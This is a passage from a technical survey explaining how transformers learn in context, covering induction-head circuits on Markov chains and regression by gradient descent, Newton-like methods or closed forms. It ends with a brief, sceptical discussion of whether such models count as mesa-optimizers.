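| 5 | b | a | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
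| 6 | a | b | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| **Probability of b** | | | **0.67** | **0.60** | **0.60** |

The last two columns agree only because I chose the factor of six to make them agree. 

In the sequence `a a a b`, the last token has not appeared before, so the context has no example of what follows it. The start-token version gives `a` and `b` equal probability, which is right when the rows are independent. The weak-matching version uses the overall mix of next tokens seen so far (`a`, `a`, `b`) and assigns `a` probability 2/3. This is sensible only if what follows `b` tends to resemble what follows `a`.

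### From overall frequencies to transitions

Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on this task, mostly with vocabularies of two or three tokens. The models were tiny, with a residual stream of 16 numbers, and each sequence had 100 tokens. They compared the model's predictions for the last token with those of each strategy using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more.

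At first the models gave every token about the same probability. The loss then dropped quickly to the level of the unigram strategy and fell only slightly for a long time. After this plateau, it dropped sharply again to near the Bayes-optimal loss. The predictions were closer to the unigram strategy than to the bigram strategy during the plateau, and became closer to the bigram strategy around the second drop. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, though at different times. The loss of a one-layer model never dropped a second time.

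The match between the outputs and each strategy is behavioural evidence. Edelman and colleagues also examined the attention patterns. Attention was uniform at the start of training. By the end, the first layer attended one token back and the second attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one, as in the construction. This makes it unlikely that the outputs match by coincidence. But attention patterns only show where a head gets its information, so this is not causal evidence.

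The long plateau raises the question of whether the unigram strategy helps or hinders further learning. Edelman and colleagues trained models on altered chains in which both tokens were about equally common in the long run, so overall frequencies were useless for prediction. These models learned much faster, with no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. This suggests that the unigram strategy hinders learning, although the altered chains were also less varied, which may have made the task easier in other ways.

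The researchers calculated the first two steps of training for a simplified linear model with two tokens. The first step pushes the second layer towards matching identical tokens but gives the first layer little information about where to look. Looking one token back becomes the strongest option only on the second step. The calculation also predicts that the first layer should briefly favor looking back any odd number of tokens. This is because, in a random two-state chain, the probabilities three steps after an a tend to favor the same token as the probabilities one step after it, while the probabilities two steps after it are as likely to favor the other token as the same one. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in their real transformers shortly before the second drop. It tests the theory better than the final loss does, since the pattern would have been hard to predict without the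 calculation.

### Longer contexts

In a chain of order $k$, the next token depends on the last $k$ tokens. If a b a a b a came from an order-2 chain, the relevant context would be "b a", which occurred once before, at positions 2 and 3, and was followed by a. The probability of a is now 1 from the raw count and 2/3 with add-one smoothing, so the prediction flips back to a. Longer contexts are more specific but recur less often. With 5 tokens there are 25 contexts of length two, and a sequence of 64 tokens contains each of them only two or three times on average.

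Edelman and colleagues extended their experiment to trigrams, where the next token depends on the previous two (order 2, since a trigram includes the predicted token). Attention-only models with three heads per layer and a context of 200 tokens went through four stages, matching uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram predictions in turn, and ended close to the Bayes-optimal loss. Models with one head per layer did no better than bigram predictions.

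A natural explanation is that a single previous-token head can copy only one earlier token into each position. To match two tokens, a circuit could use one head to copy the token one place back and another to copy the token two places back, adding a head for each further token. Earlier work had suggested that shallow transformers need a number of heads proportional to the order $k$, although Rajaraman and colleagues had shown that three layers with one head each are enough for any order.

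### One head per layer, for any order

Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues (2025), in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, prove that two layers with one head each are enough, provided there is an MLP between them. The first head writes all $k$ preceding tokens into one vector, with a different weight for each distance:

$$v_n = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^i\, e_{x_{n-i}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^i}$$

Here $e_x$ is the one-hot vector for token $x$. With $k = 2$, the token one place back has weight 1/4 and the token two places back has weight 3/4, so the order of the tokens can be recovered from the sum. At position 4 of a b a a b a, the previous token is a and the one before it is b, so $v_4 = \frac{1}{4} e_a + \frac{3}{4} e_b$.

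The last position needs a slightly different summary, because its query must include the current token. Call this $u_n$: it has weight 1/4 on the current token and 3/4 on the one before. At the last a, it is 1/4 a and 3/4 b, the same as $v_4$. A second first-layer head could compute $u_n$, but the construction allows only one, so the MLP has to derive it from $v_n$:

$$u_n = 3v_n + \frac{e_{x_n} - 3^k e_{x_{n-k}}}{\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} 3^i}$$

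The MLP adds the current token, drops the oldest one and rescales the rest. A threshold can pick out the oldest token because the powers of three always give it more than two thirds of the total weight.

The second head then compares $u$ at the last position with $v$ at every earlier position, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 only when two vectors point the same way. In the example, the similarity is 1 at position 4, 0.6 at positions 3 and 6, and about 0.32 at position 5. Multiplying these scores by a large constant sends almost all the attention to position 4, and the head copies the a there.

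The number of entries in the residual stream does not grow with $k$, but the weights must become more precise as $k$ grows. For $k = 10$, the nearest token has only about 0.003 per cent of the weight. If two contexts differ only in that token, their cosine similarity differs from 1 by only a few parts in a billion, and the constant has to be large enough to separate them. This is acceptable in a proof, but it is hard to imagine ordinary training producing such weights for long contexts.

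Training may find this construction for short contexts. Ekbote and colleagues trained a two-layer, single-head transformer on order-3 chains. The first head's attention increased with distance over the previous three tokens and was zero beyond them, much as in the construction, and the second layer's attention closely resembled the ideal pattern. Edelman and colleagues' single-head models stopped at bigrams, but those models had no MLPs, and the construction depends on one. For arbitrary $k$, the result shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, and the supporting attention patterns are from order 3. Ekbote and colleagues' proof about training covers only order 1, in a reduced model where the MLP already works and gradient descent adjusts only the position scores and one attention strength, in two separate stages.

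### Learning which earlier tokens matter

The next token in a chain may also depend on only some of the recent tokens, such as those two and five places back. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. The distances are the same in every sequence, but the transition probabilities differ between sequences, so the weights can store the distances while the counts come from the context.

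The model is a simplified two-layer transformer. After training, the first-layer heads copy tokens from a window of recent positions, one distance per head. The feed-forward part (the MLP's counterpart) selects a subset of those distances and combines the tokens found there into a feature. The second attention layer compares the current feature with every earlier one. It averages the tokens whose history exactly matches the current one at the selected distances, or the whole context if there is no match.

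Chen and colleagues show that training favours the subset with the highest modified mutual information, which measures how much the subset reveals about the next token and penalises subsets too specific to recur often. The selected subset may therefore leave out a token that affects the next one only slightly, because requiring that token to match would leave too few examples to count.

Their main theorem shows that training reaches this solution, not just that weights implementing it exist. It covers gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, applied first to the feed-forward part, then to the first attention layer, then to the second. Chen and colleagues chose these stages to simplify the analysis, and report similar convergence in experiments that trained everything at once. The theorem also assumes that each first-layer head starts with a bias toward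 its own distance, and that the second layer's attention starts out nearly uniform. So the proof explains how the parts come to work together, but some of the division of labour is already in the starting weights.

### Partial matches as a mixture of n-grams

In Chen and colleagues' final model, a history that matches at only one of two relevant positions gets no more weight than one that matches at neither. In the circuit that D'Angelo and colleagues analyse, partial matches do add weight. Its first layer has $k$ heads that each copy one of the last $k$ tokens, and the second-layer head adds $\beta$ to the attention score for every position at which an earlier context agrees with the current one. After the softmax, each agreement multiplies the weight by $e^\beta$.

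In the sequence a b a a b a, with $e^\beta = 6$ and $k = 2$, the current context is "b a". Position 4 has the same two predecessors, so its weight is 36. Position 5 matches only on the most recent token, so its weight is 6. Positions 3 and 6 match on neither, so each has weight 1. The tokens at positions 3, 4 and 6 are a's, so the probability of a is 38/44, or 0.86. As $\beta$ grows, the prediction approaches the raw order-2 count, which assigns probability 1 to a. At $\beta = 0$, the probability of a is its frequency among the tokens at positions 3 to 6, which is 3/4.

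Writing $\gamma = e^\beta - 1$ explains why this is a mixture of n-grams. A full match has weight

$$(1+\gamma)^2 = 1 + 2\gamma + \gamma^2,$$

which amounts to one vote in the overall count, $\gamma$ votes in each of the two single-token counts and $\gamma^2$ votes in the two-token count. In the example, the overall frequencies make up 9 per cent of the prediction, the single-token matches 34 per cent and the two-token match 57 per cent. If "b a" had never occurred before, the last share would be zero and the shorter contexts would take over without any separate rule.

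Classical language models used a similar method called Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, which mixes the frequencies for contexts of different lengths in fixed proportions. The attention version uses proportions that depend on the counts in each sequence. It also counts matches with gaps, such as contexts that share the older token but not the recent one.

The right value of $\beta$ depends on the amount of data. For a vocabulary of 5 tokens and order 2, an approximation from D'Angelo and colleagues gives $\beta \approx 2.0$ for a sequence of 64 tokens, so a full match counts about 59 times as much as no match. For a sequence of 1,000 tokens, it gives $\beta \approx 4.4$, and partial matches matter much less.

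The researchers tested the account on order-2 chains with 5 tokens, measuring the KL divergence from the true probabilities. With independent rows and no start token, the construction with very strong matching did badly on short sequences, as raw counting does. Setting $\beta$ by the approximation brought it close to the Bayes-optimal predictor, and trained transformers did about as well. With a start token, even strong matching was nearly optimal. In trained models, the second layer attended to partial matches when there was no start token, and to exact matches and the start token when there was one. The researchers had fixed the start token's embedding to the neutral vector the construction needs, so these models didn't have to learn it.

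In a second set of chains, the probabilities after two tokens varied around those after the more recent token alone. Add-one smoothing is no longer optimal for these chains, because a context that shares only the recent token also gives evidence about what comes next. A construction with two adjustable numbers, one match strength for each position, did as well as fully trained models, and both beat every fixed amount of additive smoothing that D'Angelo and colleagues tried. The trained models gave more weight to agreement on the recent token, which fits how the data were made, though the researchers don't claim to have proved that this is optimal. A standard two-layer transformer, with MLP and layer normalisation, had the same kind of attention pattern.

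The evidence combines a construction, a close behavioural match, and attention patterns and learned weights that resemble the construction. The account also has causal implications that would be easy to check. In a trained model with independent rows, blocking the last position's attention to the start token should remove the smoothing and leave the raw counts, so a prediction of 3/5 becomes 2/3. Changing the token after one earlier match should move the prediction by exactly that match's share of the attention.

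## Do transformers solve regression in context by gradient descent?

Counting helps when tokens repeat, but the values in a set of measurements may never repeat, so the model has to work out how they are related. In-context linear regression is the simplest problem of this kind. Each prompt lists example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow a hidden linear rule, $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, and ends with a new input, the query, for which the model must predict $y$. As with the Markov chains, the data generator draws a new rule for every prompt, so the model has to estimate $w$ from the examples. After the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the answer for the query 3 is 6, because the rule is doubling. In most experiments $x$ and $w$ are lists of the same length, roughly 5 to 20 numbers, and it takes at least that many pairs to determine the rule.

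*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) made in-context regression a standard test. It trained GPT-2-style transformers on prompts from several simple families of functions and found that, on linear functions, they predicted about as well as least squares, the textbook method that picks the $w$ with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Several procedures reach the least-squares solution. The best-known proposal is that the layers carry out gradient descent, the method researchers use to train the network itself.

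### One step on paper

Gradient descent starts from a guess for $w$, measures the error on the examples and moves the guess in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For $N$ examples, take the loss

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2.$$

A step of size $\eta$ then changes the guess to

$$w' = w + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - w \cdot x_i)\, x_i.$$

In the example, gradient descent starts at $w = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$. The errors are 2 and 4, the sum is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, and $w$ moves to 0.1 × 10/2 = 0.5, which predicts 1.5 for the query. On the second step the errors are 1.5 and 3, the sum is 7.5, and $w$ moves to 0.875, which predicts 2.625. The exact answer is 6. Each step removes a quarter of the remaining error, so it takes 17 steps in total to get within 1 per cent.

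### The same step in one attention layer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that a single head of linear attention can take one such step. Linear attention leaves out the softmax. A position receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its raw score, which can be negative or larger than 1.

Every pair is one token whose vector holds $x_i$ in one slot and $y_i$ in another. The query token holds $x_q$ and, in the $y$ slot, a 0. Set the QK circuit to compare only the $x$ slots, so that the score between two tokens is $x_i \cdot x_j$. Set the OV circuit to read only the $y$ slot, multiply it by $-\eta/N$ and write the result back to the $y$ slot. At the query, this slot becomes

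$$0 - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (x_j \cdot x_q)\, y_j \;=\; -\Big(\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_j x_j\Big)\cdot x_q \;=\; -\,w_1 \cdot x_q.$$

The sum in the large brackets is exactly the $w_1$ that one gradient step from zero produces. The slot therefore holds the negative of the prediction, and the output layer only has to flip the sign.

The head makes the same change at every example, replacing $y_i$ with $y_i - w_1 \cdot x_i$, the error that remains under the new $w$. A gradient step depends on the current $w$ only through these errors, so a second identical layer takes the second step. The table shows how the $y$ slots change in the example.

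| | Pair (1, 2) | Pair (2, 4) | Query 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| After layer 2 | 1.125 | 2.25 | −2.625 | 2.625 |

The layers change the data instead of $w$, so the values of $w$, 0.5 and 0.875, don't appear in the table. The loss is the same as if the layers had changed $w$.

The construction depends on some conditions that language models don't meet. The query must not send information to other positions, or its slot would enter the sums from the second layer on. The examples must also attend to one another in both directions. In a left-to-right model, the pair (1, 2) can't attend to (2, 4), so its slot would be 1.9 instead of 1.5 after the first layer, and the second prediction would be 2.685 instead of 2.625. The first step is still exact, because the query comes last and can attend to every example.

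Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, had independently proved a similar result for more standard transformer layers. They showed that a single layer can copy part of a vector to a later position, multiply two parts of a vector, divide by an entry or apply a linear map. A chain of nine such operations gives one gradient step on one example. They also built one step of a method that updates the exact solution of a regularised regression one example at a time. For inputs of $d$ numbers, the gradient step needs a residual stream whose size grows like $d$, and the exact update needs one that grows like $d^2$.

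### What a single trained layer learns

To see whether training finds weights like these, von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer of linear attention on prompts of 10 pairs with 10-number inputs. Each prompt had a new rule and no noise. They compared the trained layer with their construction, using the step size that gave the construction the lowest average loss. The two made almost the same predictions, and their predictions changed in almost the same way when the query changed.

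Von Oswald and colleagues compared the trained and constructed weights as well as the models' behaviour. A linear layer can double one matrix and halve another without changing its output, so they first corrected for such rescaling. The trained weights then resembled the constructed ones, and a layer that used the average of the two sets had the same loss as either. They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, which training had never required. With a suitable damping factor, the loss kept falling, as it did for gradient descent. This evidence is unusually direct because it compares weights, but it concerns only one layer without softmax.

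Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, explain why training would arrive there. They proved that, for one linear-attention layer and normally distributed inputs, weights that carry out one gradient step give the lowest possible average loss. If the $d$ numbers in each input are independent with variance 1 and the prompt has $n$ pairs, the best step size is

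$$\eta = \frac{n}{n + d + 1}.$$

For inputs of a single number and prompts of two pairs, the best step size is 0.5. It is well below 1 when there are few pairs because a small sample may not reflect the distribution of inputs. The layer has to apply the same step size to every prompt. On the example, it would move $w$ from 0 to 2.5 and predict 7.5, which is too high because the inputs 1 and 2 are larger than typical draws. Least squares adapts to the inputs in each prompt and predicts 6.

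When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer uses a different step size for each direction, smaller where the inputs vary more. This is preconditioned gradient descent. The layer's weights store the step sizes, which depend on the distribution of the training prompts.

A theorem about the lowest loss doesn't prove that training reaches it. Ahn and colleagues note that Zhang and co-workers later proved that training does reach it in the one-layer case.

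### Deeper models beat plain gradient descent

If each layer took one plain gradient step, a five-layer model would be as good as five steps. von Oswald and colleagues found that trained models with several layers did better than that. They could match the models with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every step:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_j,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs and $\gamma$ is a small number. Gradient descent is slow when inputs vary much more in one direction than in another, because a step that suits the first direction is too small for the second. Suppose $XX^\top$ has eigenvalues of 4 and 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. The transformation shrinks the first direction by a factor of 0.6 and the second by 0.9, so the eigenvalues become 1.44 and 0.81. The ratio between them falls from 4 to about 1.8, and the next step can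 work well in both directions.

For a five-layer model, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all, before the algorithm's outputs matched the model's almost perfectly. But averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones now raised the loss. So the evidence for deeper models is mainly that their outputs agree with an algorithm fitted to them, which is weaker than the evidence for one layer.

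Ahn and colleagues' theorems about deeper models are weaker than they may sound. Some of them assume that each layer can compare only $x$ slots and change only $y$ slots. Any such network performs preconditioned gradient descent whatever its remaining weights are, so these theorems determine which version is favoured, not whether gradient descent is favoured over other algorithms. When the layers could transform the inputs as well, GD++ emerged as a solution for inputs that vary equally in all directions. For most of these deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues proved only that the loss has a stationary point of the predicted form, where its slope is essentially zero. They also proved that there can be several stationary points. In their experiments, three-layer models did converge to the predicted weights, and the loss fell almost to zero.

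Akyürek and colleagues trained ordinary transformers, with softmax and MLPs, and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. On noiseless data with inputs of 8 numbers, a 16-layer model's predictions were much closer to least squares than to one gradient step or to averaging the nearest examples. With fewer than 8 example pairs, many rules fit the examples perfectly, and the model's predictions matched the rule with the smallest coefficients, which least squares also picks by convention. That rule was also the best guess, because the training rules came from a normal distribution centred on zero.

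With noisy examples, the best prediction comes from ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large $w$. In the example, the estimate changes from 10/5 to

$$\hat w = \frac{10}{5 + \lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{variance of the noise}}{\text{variance of the rules}}.$$

If the two variances are equal, $\hat w$ is 1.67 and the prediction is 5. Akyürek and colleagues changed both variances, and in every case the penalty that best matched the transformer's predictions was the Bayes-optimal one. So the model had learned how much weight to give the examples as well as how to fit a line.

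The algorithm that a model most resembled depended on its depth. One-layer models were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Models with two to four layers behaved more like ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. These results are consistent with the idea that a transformer does as much computation as its layers allow.

Akyürek and colleagues then examined a model trained on inputs of 4 numbers, using probes, which are small separate networks trained to predict a given quantity from the model's activations. The sum $\sum_i x_i y_i$ (10 in the example) became readable around layer 7 and the least-squares $w$ around layer 12, the same order in which a textbook calculation would produce them. The probes recovered the sum much less accurately from a control transformer trained on a task where $w$ was always the same.

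The probes' success doesn't favour gradient descent, though, because every method on the list uses this sum. The probe also needed an extra nonlinear layer to read the quantities well, whereas the constructions store them in a simpler form. A quantity that a probe can read isn't necessarily one that the model uses, and the experiment didn't test whether changing the encoded $w$ changes the prediction. Akyürek and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

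### Newton's method reaches the answer faster

Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use its curvature and need far fewer steps. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that transformers behave more like the second kind. Their main comparison is with iterative Newton, which computes the least-squares solution by improving an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$:

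$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k \sum_i x_i y_i.$$

In the example, $S$ is 5, the correct $M$ is 0.2, and $w$ is 10 times $M$. Starting Newton's method at $M = 0.05$ gives $w = 0.5$, the same as the first gradient step. The next $M$ is 2 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 5 × 0.05 = 0.0875. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 0.75, while each step of Newton's method squares the relative error.

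| Estimate | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2nd | 2.625 | 2.625 |
| 3rd | 3.47 | 4.10 |
| 4th | 4.10 | 5.40 |
| 5th | 4.58 | 5.94 |
| 6th | 4.93 | 5.999 |

The sixth estimate from Newton's method is the one gradient descent would reach after 32 steps. Each Newton iteration doubles the equivalent number of gradient steps, so a model that uses Newton's method should improve from layer to layer differently from one that uses gradient descent.

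Fu and colleagues tested this on the set-up of Garg and colleagues, a 12-layer GPT-2 model with softmax, prompts of up to 40 pairs and inputs of 20 numbers. They froze the model and trained a new output layer on the activations after each layer to get a prediction at every depth. For each depth, they found the number of steps at which an algorithm's errors were most similar to the model's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer added about three Newton iterations. Gradient descent took exponentially more steps to make the same progress, and some layers matched hundreds of gradient descent steps. In the example, three Newton iterations reduce a relative error of 0.75 to 0.10.

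They repeated the test with inputs that varied 100 times as much in half of the directions as in the other half. The directions changed with each prompt, so the model couldn't store suitable step sizes in its weights, unlike the layers that Ahn and colleagues analysed. Gradient descent took about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer still matched 21 iterations of Newton's method, as it had with evenly spread inputs.

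This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer in these models, but weaker evidence for Newton's method, because BFGS, a different second-order method, showed the same steady relation to depth. Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method. They also proved that a transformer can carry out $k$ Newton iterations with $k + 8$ layers. Their construction would give a 12-layer model four iterations, but the trained one matched 21, so the trained layers must work more efficiently. The construction also differs from the trained model in that its attention has no softmax and lets every position attend to every other.

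The disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues is smaller than it looks. They too found that deeper models beat plain gradient descent, and GD++ uses $XX^\top$, which is the curvature of the loss up to a constant factor. Fu and colleagues cite a later finding by Vladymyrov and co-workers that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method and converge as fast. They take this as support for their claim, but it could equally support von Oswald and colleagues' view. The experiments agree on the speed. Whether to call the procedure improved gradient descent or a second-order method depends partly on how one defines the two.

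### Least squares by a single division

For a small enough problem, no iteration is necessary. Suppose the rule is a straight line with an intercept. The least-squares prediction at a query $u$ has a closed form:

$$\hat y(u) = \bar y + \frac{C}{V}(u - \bar x),$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the means of the examples, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ is the covariance of inputs and outputs. In the example, the means are 1.5 and 3, $V$ is 0.25 and $C$ is 0.5, so the prediction is 3 + 2 × 1.5 = 6.

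Linear attention can calculate $V$, $C$ and the means, since each is a sum of products, but dividing by $V$ is harder. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, does this with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose the vector has four entries, $V$, $-V$ and two tiny ones proportional to $C$ and $-C$. The large entries fix the standard deviation at about $V/\sqrt{2}$, so rescaling makes the tiny entries proportional to $C/V$. The idea comes from the division step that Akyürek and colleagues used. Two layers with two heads and a residual stream of four numbers are enough. The first layer subtracts the means, and the second does the division.

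Hagiwara also trained models of this size, with 50 noisy pairs in each prompt. If a model divides in this way, the reciprocal of the standard deviation inside its second normalisation step should follow $1/V$ from prompt to prompt. The correlation between the two exceeded 0.9 in only two of ten training runs and ranged from 0.22 to 0.82 in the others. Hagiwara analysed one of the two successful runs in detail. The model's output followed the closed form almost exactly, although it split the calculation between positions in a way that the construction doesn't. The training setup also made the task easier, because the target was the least-squares answer itself and a penalty pushed the output weights towards zero.

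*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), an earlier version without the mask that keeps the query out of the averages, again reported a correlation above 0.9 in two of ten runs. The most accurate of the ten models had a correlation of only 0.51, and Hagiwara concluded that it probably used another method.

So small models can learn something like the closed form, but most of these didn't clearly do so. Gradient descent is not a plausible alternative for the model Hagiwara analysed, because it needs four steps with a well-chosen step size to reach a similar error, and the model has two layers. An intervention would be a better test than correlations. Replacing the standard deviation in the second layer with the value from a prompt whose inputs have twice the variance should halve the slope and leave the rest of the prediction unchanged. In the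 example, the answer would change from 6 to 4.5.

### Classification

Many in-context tasks ask for a label, not a number. In logistic regression, the standard linear method for two classes, the label $y$ is 0 or 1, and the model predicts the probability of a 1 as $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A gradient step has the same form as before, with the probability in place of the linear prediction:

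$$w' = w + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - \sigma(w \cdot x_i)\big)\, x_i.$$

At $w = 0$, every probability is 1/2, so the error on each example is $+1/2$ or $-1/2$. The first step is then a weighted sum of labels, which one linear-attention layer can compute exactly. For example, with an input of −1 labeled 0 and an input of 2 labeled 1, the sum is (−0.5)(−1) + (0.5)(2) = 1.5. Averaging over the two examples with $\eta = 1$ gives $w = 0.75$, so the predicted probability of label 1 at the query 3 is $\sigma(2.25)$, or about 0.90.

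Classification differs from regression at the second step. The errors are now $0 - \sigma(-0.75) = -0.32$ and $1 - \sigma(1.5) = 0.18$. A linear-attention layer that subtracts $w \cdot x_i$ from the stored errors would get 0.25 and −1 instead, and would go on to fit a straight line to the labels. To continue with logistic regression, the model has to store $w \cdot x_i$ at each example and pass it through $\sigma$. An MLP can apply $\sigma$ because this needs no information from other positions. A stack that alternates attention layers and MLPs could therefore carry out several steps, but it would have to store an extra number per example.

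This is again a statement about possible weights. For logistic regression, von Oswald and colleagues refer to an earlier construction by Zhmoginov and co-workers rather than giving their own analysis. They tested a related use of MLPs on regression with sine waves. An MLP first turned each input into features, and a linear-attention layer then acted on those features. The trained model behaved much like a network whose last layer had taken one gradient step on the examples. The same arrangement would suit classification problems where no straight line can separate the classes.

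### Objections

Almost all of the close matches to gradient descent come from linear attention. With softmax, von Oswald and colleagues still found similarities after some changes to the architecture, but the alignment was worse. Each of their tokens also contained both $x$ and its $y$, unlike tokens in text. When they fed in $x$ and $y$ as separate tokens, a two-layer model matched one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. They could get this model to train only with softmax in the first layer. Shortly before the loss dropped, that layer began to copy from the neighbouring token, apparently to join each $x$ to its $y$. The previous-token head in an induction circuit does a similar job, so the gradient step may depend on the same kind of copying.

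A more damaging objection concerns prompts altered to mislead the model. A transformer that runs a particular algorithm should make the same mistakes on these prompts as that algorithm. Suppose an attacker raises the second $y$ in the example. The prediction rises by 0.3 per unit under one gradient step and by 1.2 per unit under least squares. Adding 15 moves the one-step prediction from 1.5 to the attacker's target of 6, but it moves the least-squares prediction from 6 to 24, so an attack designed for one method misses its target on the other. Anwar and colleagues reported in 2024 that such attacks transfer poorly between transformers and least squares. This suggests that the two are not the same function, however well they agree on ordinary prompts. A transformer could still approximate least squares on the kinds of prompts common in training and do something else elsewhere.

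Hill and colleagues reported in 2025 that trained transformers fail on prompts from outside their training distribution that least squares would solve. A failure on larger inputs is evidence against least squares and Newton's method, which adapt to the scale of the inputs, but gradient descent with a stored step size would be expected to fail there too. If the inputs in the example are multiplied by four, the pairs become (4, 8) and (8, 16) and the rule is still doubling. Least squares again gives $w = 2$, but gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves from 0 to 8, then to −16, and keeps getting worse. In the one-layer models of von Oswald and colleagues, the loss rose outside the training range just as it did for gradient descent with a fixed step size.

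That reply doesn't help much with the deep models, because they are the ones that match least squares and Newton's method on familiar prompts. They have probably learned an approximation to the exact solution that holds over the range of prompts they were trained on. For many purposes this counts as solving regression, but it is a weaker claim than saying that they implement least squares or Newton's method.

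Applying these results to language models is the largest extrapolation. Dai and co-workers concluded from experiments on language tasks that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning by gradient descent. Shen and co-workers argued in 2023 that language models in real use do not learn in context this way. The regression experiments can't settle this disagreement because their models were trained only on regression prompts, whereas a language model has no such training objective and has to pick up in-context learning from text.

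One way to test the gradient-descent account is to change the order of the examples. A full gradient step adds up the examples, so it gives the same answer in any order. But researchers have repeatedly found that order affects a language model's results. This test isn't decisive, because a model that reads from left to right can't carry out the multi-step construction exactly. Still, if order matters a lot, the gradient-descent account needs an additional explanation for it.

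### Is there an optimiser inside the model?

von Oswald and colleagues say that their trained transformers become "mesa-optimizers", a term from Hubinger and colleagues (2019) for an optimiser that arises inside a trained network. Training is the outer optimiser, which adjusts the network's weights. The inner one would adjust a small model, here $w$, while the network processes a prompt. In a follow-up in 2023, the same group argued that transformers are strongly biased towards learning gradient-based procedures of this kind. The claim attracted attention beyond machine learning theory because Hubinger and colleagues were worried about safety. An inner optimiser might pursue a different objective from the one that its designers trained the network on.

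The evidence for gradient descent is strongest in the one-layer linear model, but the word "optimiser" fits that model least well. After one gradient step from zero weights, the prediction is a sum of the labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. Statisticians would recognise this as a form of smoothing, and the layer doesn't compare alternatives or check its result. The word fits better when the layer is applied repeatedly, because in that experiment the loss kept falling, as it would under an optimisation rule. If the match to GD++ reflects what happens inside deeper models, each layer acts on the errors that the previous one left. If a model instead uses a closed-form solution, as Hagiwara proposes for the smallest ones, it reaches the minimum of the loss without searching for it, and calling it an optimiser would stretch the term.

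None of these models shows the mismatch between inner and outer objectives that worried Hubinger and colleagues. The inner objective is the squared error on the examples in the prompt, and the outer objective is the squared error on the query. The two agree because the same rule generated the examples and the query. The inner objective is also fixed in the weights and applies only to the numbers in the prompt, so the network cannot optimise anything else. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesise that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, but they expect their linear models to explain only part of the process. To support the hypothesis, someone would have to find a quantity that successive layers of a language model reduce, and show that changing the examples' errors in the activations changes the next layer's update as a gradient step would.

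## When does a model learn a new task, and when does it recognise an old one?

Each training prompt for the regression models of von Oswald and colleagues used a new rule, so the models had to estimate the rule from the examples in the prompt. When the training prompts draw on a finite set of rules, a model can instead store the rules in its weights and use the examples to work out which one applies. Researchers call this "memorising", and they use "generalising" for estimating the rule from the context alone. Both count as in-context learning. They differ most on a rule that never occurred in training, where a memorising model can only use the rules it has stored.

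### Regression with a limited stock of rules

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, drew $M$ regression rules at random before training and built every training prompt from one of them. Each input had 8 numbers, and each prompt held up to 16 noisy pairs. The best predictor for such prompts averages the stored rules $w_1, \dots, w_M$, and gives a rule more weight the better it fits the examples:

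$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise.

Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) again, with a noise variance of 0.25, and suppose the only stored rules are "multiply by 1.5" and "multiply by 3". The squared errors add up to 1.25 for the first rule and 5 for the second, so the memorising predictor gives the first rule more than 99.9 per cent of the weight and predicts 4.5 for the query 3. Ridge regression, the best predictor when every prompt has a fresh rule from a normal distribution, predicts 5.7, which is closer to the 6 that doubling gives. If doubling had been a third stored rule, the memorising predictor would have predicted about 5.9, which is closer still.

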